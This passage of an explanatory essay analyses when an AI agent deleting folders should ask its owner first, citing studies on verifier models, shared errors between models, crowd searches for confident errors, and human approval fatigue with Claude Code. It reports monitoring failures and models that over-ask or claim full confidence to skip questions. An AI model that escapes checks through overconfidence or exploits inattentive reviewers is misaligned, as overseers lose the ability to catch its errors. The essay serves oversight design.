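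Comparison with a single action is also a low bar. The best single action, archiving everything, is worth 6 per folder, while asking about every folder is worth 8.916. Learning from random questions moves the agent towards 6 per folder rather than 8.916.

Asking before acting helps more than checking afterwards. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) analyses questions asked at random, whose answers reveal the best action before the agent acts. For a million decisions, two actions and 50,000 questions, its upper bound on total regret is about 550, compared with about 5,300 for the textbook method. An agent that asks first can take the best action in every round with a question, which makes up for some of its losses in other rounds.

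These limits restrict the number of questions but don't count asking as a loss. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) reports that if each question adds to the loss, the worst-case total loss over T decisions grows in proportion to T^(2/3). A thousand times as many decisions then lead to a hundred times the total loss. The paper's methods do better when the losses from each action change little over time.

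### Asking a second model

A second model can check far more decisions than a person can. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested such checks on factual questions. They first tested a trained detector that used only the agreement among a model's repeated answers. It was hardly better than existing methods, so they concluded that little more could be gained without another source of information.

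Their method works in two stages:

1. Sample ten answers from the first model and measure how far they agree in meaning.
2. If they agree very closely, accept the answer. If they disagree strongly, reject it.
3. If agreement is in between, sample ten answers from a second model, the verifier, and accept or reject the first model's answer according to how well the two sets match.

Xue and colleagues tried 20 pairings of five models on three sets of questions. Adding Llama-3-70B as the verifier raised the AUROC over self-consistency alone by an average of 0.10 on two of the sets and 0.07 on the third. Even a verifier weaker than the first model helped, though it worked best when used on only some of the questions.

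The extra computation, relative to the self-consistency check, is roughly

p × (size of the verifier / size of the first model)

where p is the share of questions that reach the verifier. If a model with 70 billion parameters checks every answer from one with 7 billion, the extra computation is ten times the original amount. Xue and colleagues could skip 13.5 to 28 per cent of these checks and keep 95 per cent of the improvement.

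However, the method saves verifier calls by accepting the most consistent answers unchecked, so it also accepts a wrong answer that the first model repeats every time. The second model provides outside information, but the first model's consistency still determines when it is used. To catch these confident errors, a designer should have the second model check every action above a certain level of possible harm, or a random share of all actions, however consistent the agent is.

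### When two models make the same mistake

A second model helps only if it disagrees with the agent when the agent is wrong. Let v be the chance that the second model is also wrong in such a case, and s the chance that two wrong answers are the same. Then

share of errors caught = 1 − v × s

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured s on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, from a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent at random.

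Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their companies and architectures differed. One pair on Helm, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The table combines these figures with illustrative values of v.

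| Situation | v | s | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model is rarely wrong, and wrong answers are random | 0.2 | 0.33 | 93% |
| Second model is rarely wrong, with agreement as on Helm | 0.2 | 0.60 | 88% |
| The same questions are hard for both models | 0.5 | 0.60 | 70% |
| The same, for a yes-or-no decision | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Both models leave out the true state | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The deletion agent makes a yes-or-no decision, and such a decision can be wrong in only one way, so s is always 1. If the second model approves half of the agent's harmful deletions, it saves 10 of the 20 sole copies. If neither model represents the concept of a sole copy, the second model saves none.

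Adding more checking models doesn't catch the errors that all of them make. Suppose 30 per cent of sole copies look like duplicates to every model, and each checking model independently misses a fifth of the rest. One checker catches 56 per cent of the errors, two catch 67 per cent and three catch 69 per cent, but no number of checkers can catch more than 70 per cent.

The comparison by Tan and colleagues is more encouraging, because the second model rarely shared the first one's self-consistent errors. It used open-ended questions and counted an error as shared only if the second model also repeated it every time, so the result is not directly comparable with the 60 per cent on Helm. Tan and colleagues also tested four verifiers on such errors made by a smaller Qwen model. The best, a large model from a different series, raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879.

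Different information can help more than a different model. If a duplicate and a sole copy look identical in the data that both models receive, adding the second model doesn't remove the limit for indistinguishable worlds. A much simpler program with access to the backup index could tell the duplicate from the sole copy.

Shared errors also distort measurements. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that the grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A designer who wants to know an agent's error rate therefore still needs people to audit a random sample, including cases the second model approved. If the second model has stopped half of the harmful deletions, about 1 per cent of the remaining cases are errors, and finding one takes about 300 audits instead of 149.

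### People who search for confident errors

Random audits are inefficient when errors are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that looks for hate speech on web pages so that advertisers can avoid it. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier recognises 95 per cent of those pages, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed. The paper proposes paying people to search for the missed pages instead.

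Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, received one cent for a basic task and up to 50 cents for a page that the classifier got wrong. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer and was highest when it had been completely certain. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, checked the submissions.

The first versions of the scheme didn't work well. Workers had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so Attenberg and colleagues began showing them the classifier's verdict immediately. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easy to find but not what the researchers wanted. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In response, the researchers set a separate task for each type of error.

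They compared the final version with the usual practice of checking a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores. For adult content, 16 per cent of the sample were errors, compared with more than 25 per cent of the workers' submissions. For hate speech, the figures were 9 and 27 per cent. The classifier had called a quarter of the errors that workers found harmless with 100 per cent confidence, whereas it had only narrowly misclassified most of those in the random sample. The errors that workers found also seemed to form coherent groups rather than being isolated cases.

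These percentages don't estimate how often the classifier fails in use, because nobody knows the probability that a worker will come across a given page. In a random audit, the designer knows the probability of selecting each case and can divide by it to estimate the error rate. An audit can therefore estimate how common a kind of error is once a search has shown that it exists.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of where to look. They use "unknown unknown" for any error made with high confidence. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats, which confidently labels a white dog as a cat. Their method needs only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, plus a person or other source that can supply true labels:

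1. Collect the cases in which the classifier is confident of the answer that would do most harm if wrong.
2. Group them by their features and confidence scores, with a short description of each group, such as "white animals".
3. Ask for the true label of one random case from each group.
4. From then on, pick the group that has the best combination of past discoveries and remaining uncertainty, and ask about another random case from it.

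Each confident error found earns a reward of 1, minus a penalty for asking the question. The method gives more weight to recent results because each question removes a case from the group, which changes the share of errors among the remaining cases.

Lakkaraju and colleagues state that this approach assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. If the features can't, no method can use past discoveries to find new errors, so guided search is no better than blind search.

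In the deletion example, grouping questions by department helps mainly after the first sole copy is found. Suppose ten departments have 100 folders each, and one department holds all 20 sole copies. Asking five questions per department gives a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one sole copy, compared with about 65 per cent for 50 questions at random. Once one is found, asking about the other 95 folders in that department finds all the rest. With random questions, the designer would have to ask about nearly every folder to do the same.

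Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combine crowd workers with an algorithm that decides where to search. AI developers now do similar searches, which they call red-teaming. Attenberg and colleagues had already compared their workers to hackers whom companies hire to break into their own systems.

### Errors that every check shares

All these methods compare the agent's action with what a person or another system judges to be right. An owner who has forgotten that the other copy of an archive no longer exists will tell the auditor that the archive is safe to delete. If owners mistake half of the sole copies for duplicates, audits will show an error rate of 1 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, and more audits will only make the wrong figure more precise. Weighting each audited case by the inverse of its audit probability corrects for how the system selected cases,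 but not for wrong answers.

Two checks can also agree and still leave many errors unfound. Suppose a second model and a team of searchers each find 10 sole copies, and 5 of these are the same. If the two worked independently and could find every kind of error, a standard estimate of the total would be 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. But they would produce the same figures if there were another 30 sole copies of a kind that neither can recognise.

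A check that doesn't rely on anyone's belief can expose some of these shared errors. Before emptying the recycle bin, the storage system could try to restore each deleted folder from another copy. If the restoration fails, the folder was a sole copy, even if the agent, the owner and the second model all thought otherwise. But somebody still has to choose the test, and a successful restoration doesn't show whether a court has ordered the owner to preserve the original. If nobody involved knows of such an order, neither an audit nor a search will find the mistake.

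## Counting unnecessary questions and choosing a rule

No rule for asking catches every error, and rules that catch more usually require more questions to the owner. The table compares the main rules on 1,000 folders. In each cell, the figure before the slash is based on the true frequencies: 979 copies, one folder in use and 20 sole copies. The figure after the slash is based on the assumption that sole copies never occur, which gives 999 copies and one folder in use. The owner always answers correctly, each question costs 1, and the figures are rounded averages.

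| Rule | Questions | Unnecessary questions | Missed questions | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated value of asking (deletes everything) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 1 | −10,300 / 9,900 |
| Minimax regret (asks about everything) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 979 / 999 | 0 / 0 | 8,916 / 8,996 |
| Worst-case rule (archives everything) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 979 / 999 | 6,000 / 6,000 |
| Random audit of 5 per cent | 50 / 50 | 49 / 50 | 20 / 1 | −9,339 / 9,855 |
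| Novelty trigger | 114 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 5 / 1 | 5,692 / 9,810 |
| Perfect trigger | 21 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9,895 / 9,995 |

The audit row assumes that nobody corrects the agent after an audit finds an error. The novelty trigger is assumed to catch 80 per cent of sole copies and to fire on 10 per cent of other folders. The perfect trigger, which no designer can build, prompts a question only when the answer would change what the agent does.

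The number of missed questions is a poor guide to choosing a rule on its own. The worst-case agent misses 979, but each answer would only have let it delete a copy instead of archiving it, a gain of 4 before the cost of asking. The agent that deletes everything misses 21, and 20 of those lose it 1,006 each.

### What each rule depends on

Deleting without asking earns 904 more than asking about everything if the agent's list of states is complete, and 19,216 less if 2 per cent of folders are sole copies. A designer should therefore prefer asking if they think there is more than about a 4.5 per cent chance that 2 per cent of folders are sole copies.

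An agent that uses minimax regret asks about everything only if it has listed some harm from deleting. An agent with a margin for unlisted states asks about everything if the designer makes the margin large enough. Both rules also depend on the owner reading a thousand questions carefully.

The worst-case rule depends on archiving being harmless even in states that nobody has listed. That is plausible for storage, but the same assumption would be hard to justify for withholding a medicine.

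The audit stops only one of the 20 harmful deletions of sole copies, so it is worth little unless somebody uses the results to correct the agent.

The novelty trigger's total depends most on its assumed catch rate. If it caught half of the sole copies instead of 80 per cent, the total would fall from 5,692 to −338. With the same false alarms, it has to catch about 82 per cent to do better than archiving everything and 96 per cent to do better than asking about everything. Only tests on real sole copies can show how many it catches.

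### When asking every time pays

The payoffs also show how common an unlisted danger must be before asking every time beats deleting. Let x be the share of folders that are sole copies, and keep one folder in a thousand in use:

1. Deleting without asking is worth 9.90 − 1,010x per folder.
2. Asking every time is worth 8.996 − 4x.
3. Asking is better when 1,006x is more than 0.904, which means x is above about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,113.

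The threshold depends on the penalties for asking a question and for losing an archive. If the penalty for a question is 3, sole copies have to be more common than 1 in 346 for asking to be worthwhile. If instead the penalty for a lost archive is 100,000, 1 in 111,000 is enough. Once the penalty for a question reaches about 4, archiving everything is better than asking, however rare sole copies are.

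With the assumed catch and false-alarm rates, the novelty trigger is the best practical rule in the table when between 1 in 8,900 and 1 in 248 folders are sole copies. The agent should delete without asking if sole copies are rarer than that, and ask every time if they are more common.

### Paying for help that can't be worth it

These comparisons assume that an agent follows its rule. Language models that make the decision themselves often respond poorly to the penalty for asking. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer by itself or hand the question to an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, but consulting the expert incurred a fixed penalty and a penalty for waiting. The researchers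 tried 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fixed penalty and waiting penalty.

They measured each model's confidence separately, with a prompt that didn't mention an expert, and calibrated it. A model that maximized its expected score would consult when

confidence < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting charge

At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5, while one that answered wrongly by itself scored 0. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8 to 94.1 per cent of these trials, depending on the model.

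The expert's stated accuracy also had little effect on how often the models consulted. When consulting was free, raising that accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. The models could nearly always identify the larger of two numbers, so difficulty reading the figures does not explain the result.

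Confidence somewhat affected how often the models consulted. When waiting was free, they consulted 38 to 98 per cent of the time on the tenth of questions where they were least confident, and 0 to 52 per cent of the time where they were most confident. A model can therefore ask far too often overall and still ask least when it is confidently wrong.

You and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode and took each decision from the first token of the reply, so a model that reasons first might do better. In a wider check of 46 models, including some available only through their developers' services, at least 28 still consulted more than 5 per cent of the time when doing so guaranteed a loss.

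Moving the decision outside the model improved scores. In a separate task, eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions, with a larger model as the expert. You et al. kept both sets of answers fixed and used an external program to choose between them by expected score. The program's choices earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices. Replacing confidence on each question with a single measured accuracy for each model worked about as well, with gains of 0.185 to 0.276 points.

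The second version is useful against confident errors because it does not depend on the model's confidence in a particular case. But at any given price, it sends either every question to the expert or none. The measured accuracy also covers only the kinds of question in the test, so it would not reflect a danger missing from the tester's sample.

### A robot that has just failed

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, studied a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task. It can act on its own diagnosis of the cause or ask a person. The right repair costs 1, the wrong one costs 11 including the retry, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80 per cent of the time, gives a useless reply 15 per cent of the time and names a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

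1. Acting costs p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.
2. Asking costs 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.
3. The two are equal at p = 5 / 8.5, or about 0.588. The robot should ask if its accuracy is lower than this.

Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models. When a robot dropped an object, the two models they studied most closely identified the cause from camera images about 32 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, a robot should ask when the penalty for a question is less than about 5.3. The researchers varied the penalty from 1 to 10, but no model adjusted how often it asked accordingly. Three always asked when told the penalties, one asked in 77 to 97 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.2 asked in only 19 to 29 per cent.

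The sixth, Cosmos-Reason2, shows how a sound rule can fail when it relies on an agent's own confidence. Given only the costs, the model asked in 89 per cent of cases. When the prompt also included a rule to ask whenever the model's chance of being right was below the threshold, it asked in only 11 per cent, because it always stated a confidence of 100.

When the four models with enough data did ask, one answer raised their accuracy to between 0.70 and 0.81, close to the person's own reliability. Those answers used the same words as the list of possible causes. When the person instead used ordinary language to describe what they had seen, two models' accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 0.771 to 0.480.

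The robot could also check its force sensors, which took less effort than asking. From their readings, a simple classifier could identify the cause of a dropped object 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for image classifiers. When given the force readings as text, four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause. Checking a sensor, or a backup index in the deletion example, can therefore replace some questions.

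Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs instead of the model's confidence. Their evidence comes from 35 or 36 test cases per type of failure, and every true cause was on the model's list of options.

### Question rates in robots and computer assistants

Earlier robot planners tried to reduce questions by calibrating confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, in which a language model proposes four possible next steps and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model scores all five, and the program keeps every option above a threshold set using about 400 examples with known answers. If more than one option remains, the robot asks for help.

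In a task where a robot arm sorted toy food, KnowNo met its target of 75 per cent success but needed help in 58 per cent of steps and 92 per cent of trials. In a kitchen task with a target of 85 per cent, it needed help 67 per cent of the time. In both tasks, the robot needed help 14 percentage points more often under an uncalibrated rule with the same success rate.

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) separated useful questions from needless ones. Its planner looks up earlier examples, with explanations of which options were valid, before it scores new options. The table compares this planner with KnowNo on 200 kitchen tasks, with and without the calibrated threshold.

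| Method | Asks | Asks when the task is clear | Wrong when it doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning with a threshold | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning without one | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo asked on half of the clear tasks and was still wrong in more than a third of the cases where it didn't ask. Its success target is an average over all tasks, including those where a person helps, so the error rate when it doesn't ask can be higher than the target allows. The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration examples. The version without a threshold did best on both kinds of error, but it has no guarantee.

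A benchmark's scoring of questions can favour the wrong agent. *PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that help people with continuing tasks, divides the share of correct steps by one plus the average number of questions per step. In the deletion example, the agent that never asks would score 0.979 despite destroying 20 sole copies, while the agent that asks about every folder would score 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The score suits tasks in which all errors are about equally harmful and asking a question is roughly as bad as making an error.

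Current computer assistants also ask many questions that don't help. In the original HiL-Bench results, only 26 to 57 per cent of the models' questions addressed a real gap. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out web tasks for simulated users who explained what they wanted in their own words. Only 24 per cent of the models' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its average task completion, which went from 0.434 to 0.421. In most failures, the agent had heard a requirement but acted on it incorrectly, which a question at the start can't prevent.

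### Questions people stop reading

Anthropic has published data on Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised the findings, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports that Claude Code asks more often than people interrupt it on complex tasks. These rates don't measure how many of the questions were unnecessary or how many the agent should have asked but didn't.

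Claude Code can also request approval before it runs a command or changes a file, however confident it is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

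A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. Hyrax, a software blog that relays Anthropic's figures, reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval as the default in its own product, so an independent test would be valuable.

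Inattention can remove almost all the benefit of asking. Suppose the deletion agent asks about every folder, but the owner notices a harmful deletion with probability h and otherwise approves it. The total for 1,000 folders is

−10,300 + 20,216h − 1,000

With h at 5 per cent, this is −10,289, almost the same as never asking. Asking about everything beats archiving everything only if the owner catches more than about 86 per cent of harmful deletions. The rate for folders may differ from the rate for commands, so a designer should measure it before relying on a rule that asks often.

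Users may pay more attention to fewer, larger questions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference is a good reason to test whether an owner reviews a list of proposed deletions more carefully than a series of separate prompts.

### Choosing and combining rules

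The right rule depends on whether people can undo the harm, whether a safe action exists, and whether there is any sign of the error before the agent acts. A designer should answer these questions for each type of action, without using the agent's confidence.

| Can people undo the harm? | Is there a safe action? | Does the error show beforehand? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Act without asking, and audit a random share |
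| No | Yes | Yes | Ask about flagged cases, and take the safe action until somebody answers |
| No | Yes | No | Take the safe action, and ask before doing anything else |
| No | No | Yes | Ask every time, unless tests show that the trigger misses almost nothing |
| No | No | No | Ask every time, or leave the action to a person |

The procedure then has six steps:

1. Make the harm reversible if possible. Suppose a recycle bin reduces the loss from deleting a sole copy from 1,000 to 20. Deleting all 1,000 folders without asking is then worth 9,300, more than the 8,916 from asking about all of them. The bin has to keep folders for longer than owners take to notice a loss.
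2. Choose what the agent does when nobody answers. If it archives the folders that the novelty trigger flags, without asking about them, the total with 20 sole copies is 5,414. Asking about them gives 5,692, so an absent owner costs relatively little.
3. Look for a cheap check that makes the error visible, such as searching the backups, and run it before every irreversible action, however confident the agent is.
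4. Put the trigger outside the agent, and set it using measured error rates, the largest plausible loss and the price of a question. An agent may ask additional questions when its own calculation favours them, but that calculation should never cancel a question the external rule requires.
5. Measure the owner's attention by occasionally including a request that they ought to refuse, with the action itself disabled. If they approve many of these, reduce the number of questions or use the safe action more often.
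6. Keep a random audit running under every rule, and correct the agent when the audit finds an error.

An agent can also use the rules in sequence. Suppose it asks about 300 folders chosen at random. If any is a sole copy, it asks about all the rest, and otherwise it deletes the rest without asking. When 2 per cent of the folders are sole copies, it finds at least one among the 300 in more than 99 per cent of runs, and its average total is about 8,885. When no folder is a sole copy, its total is about 9,629, which is 633 more than if it had asked about everything.

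This combination is weaker against rarer dangers. If one folder in 200 is a sole copy, there is a 22 per cent chance that the first 300 contain none, in which case the agent goes on to delete about three or four sole copies. If each sole copy were worth 100,000 instead of 1,000, the agent should keep asking or archive the remaining folders, even after 300 harmless answers.
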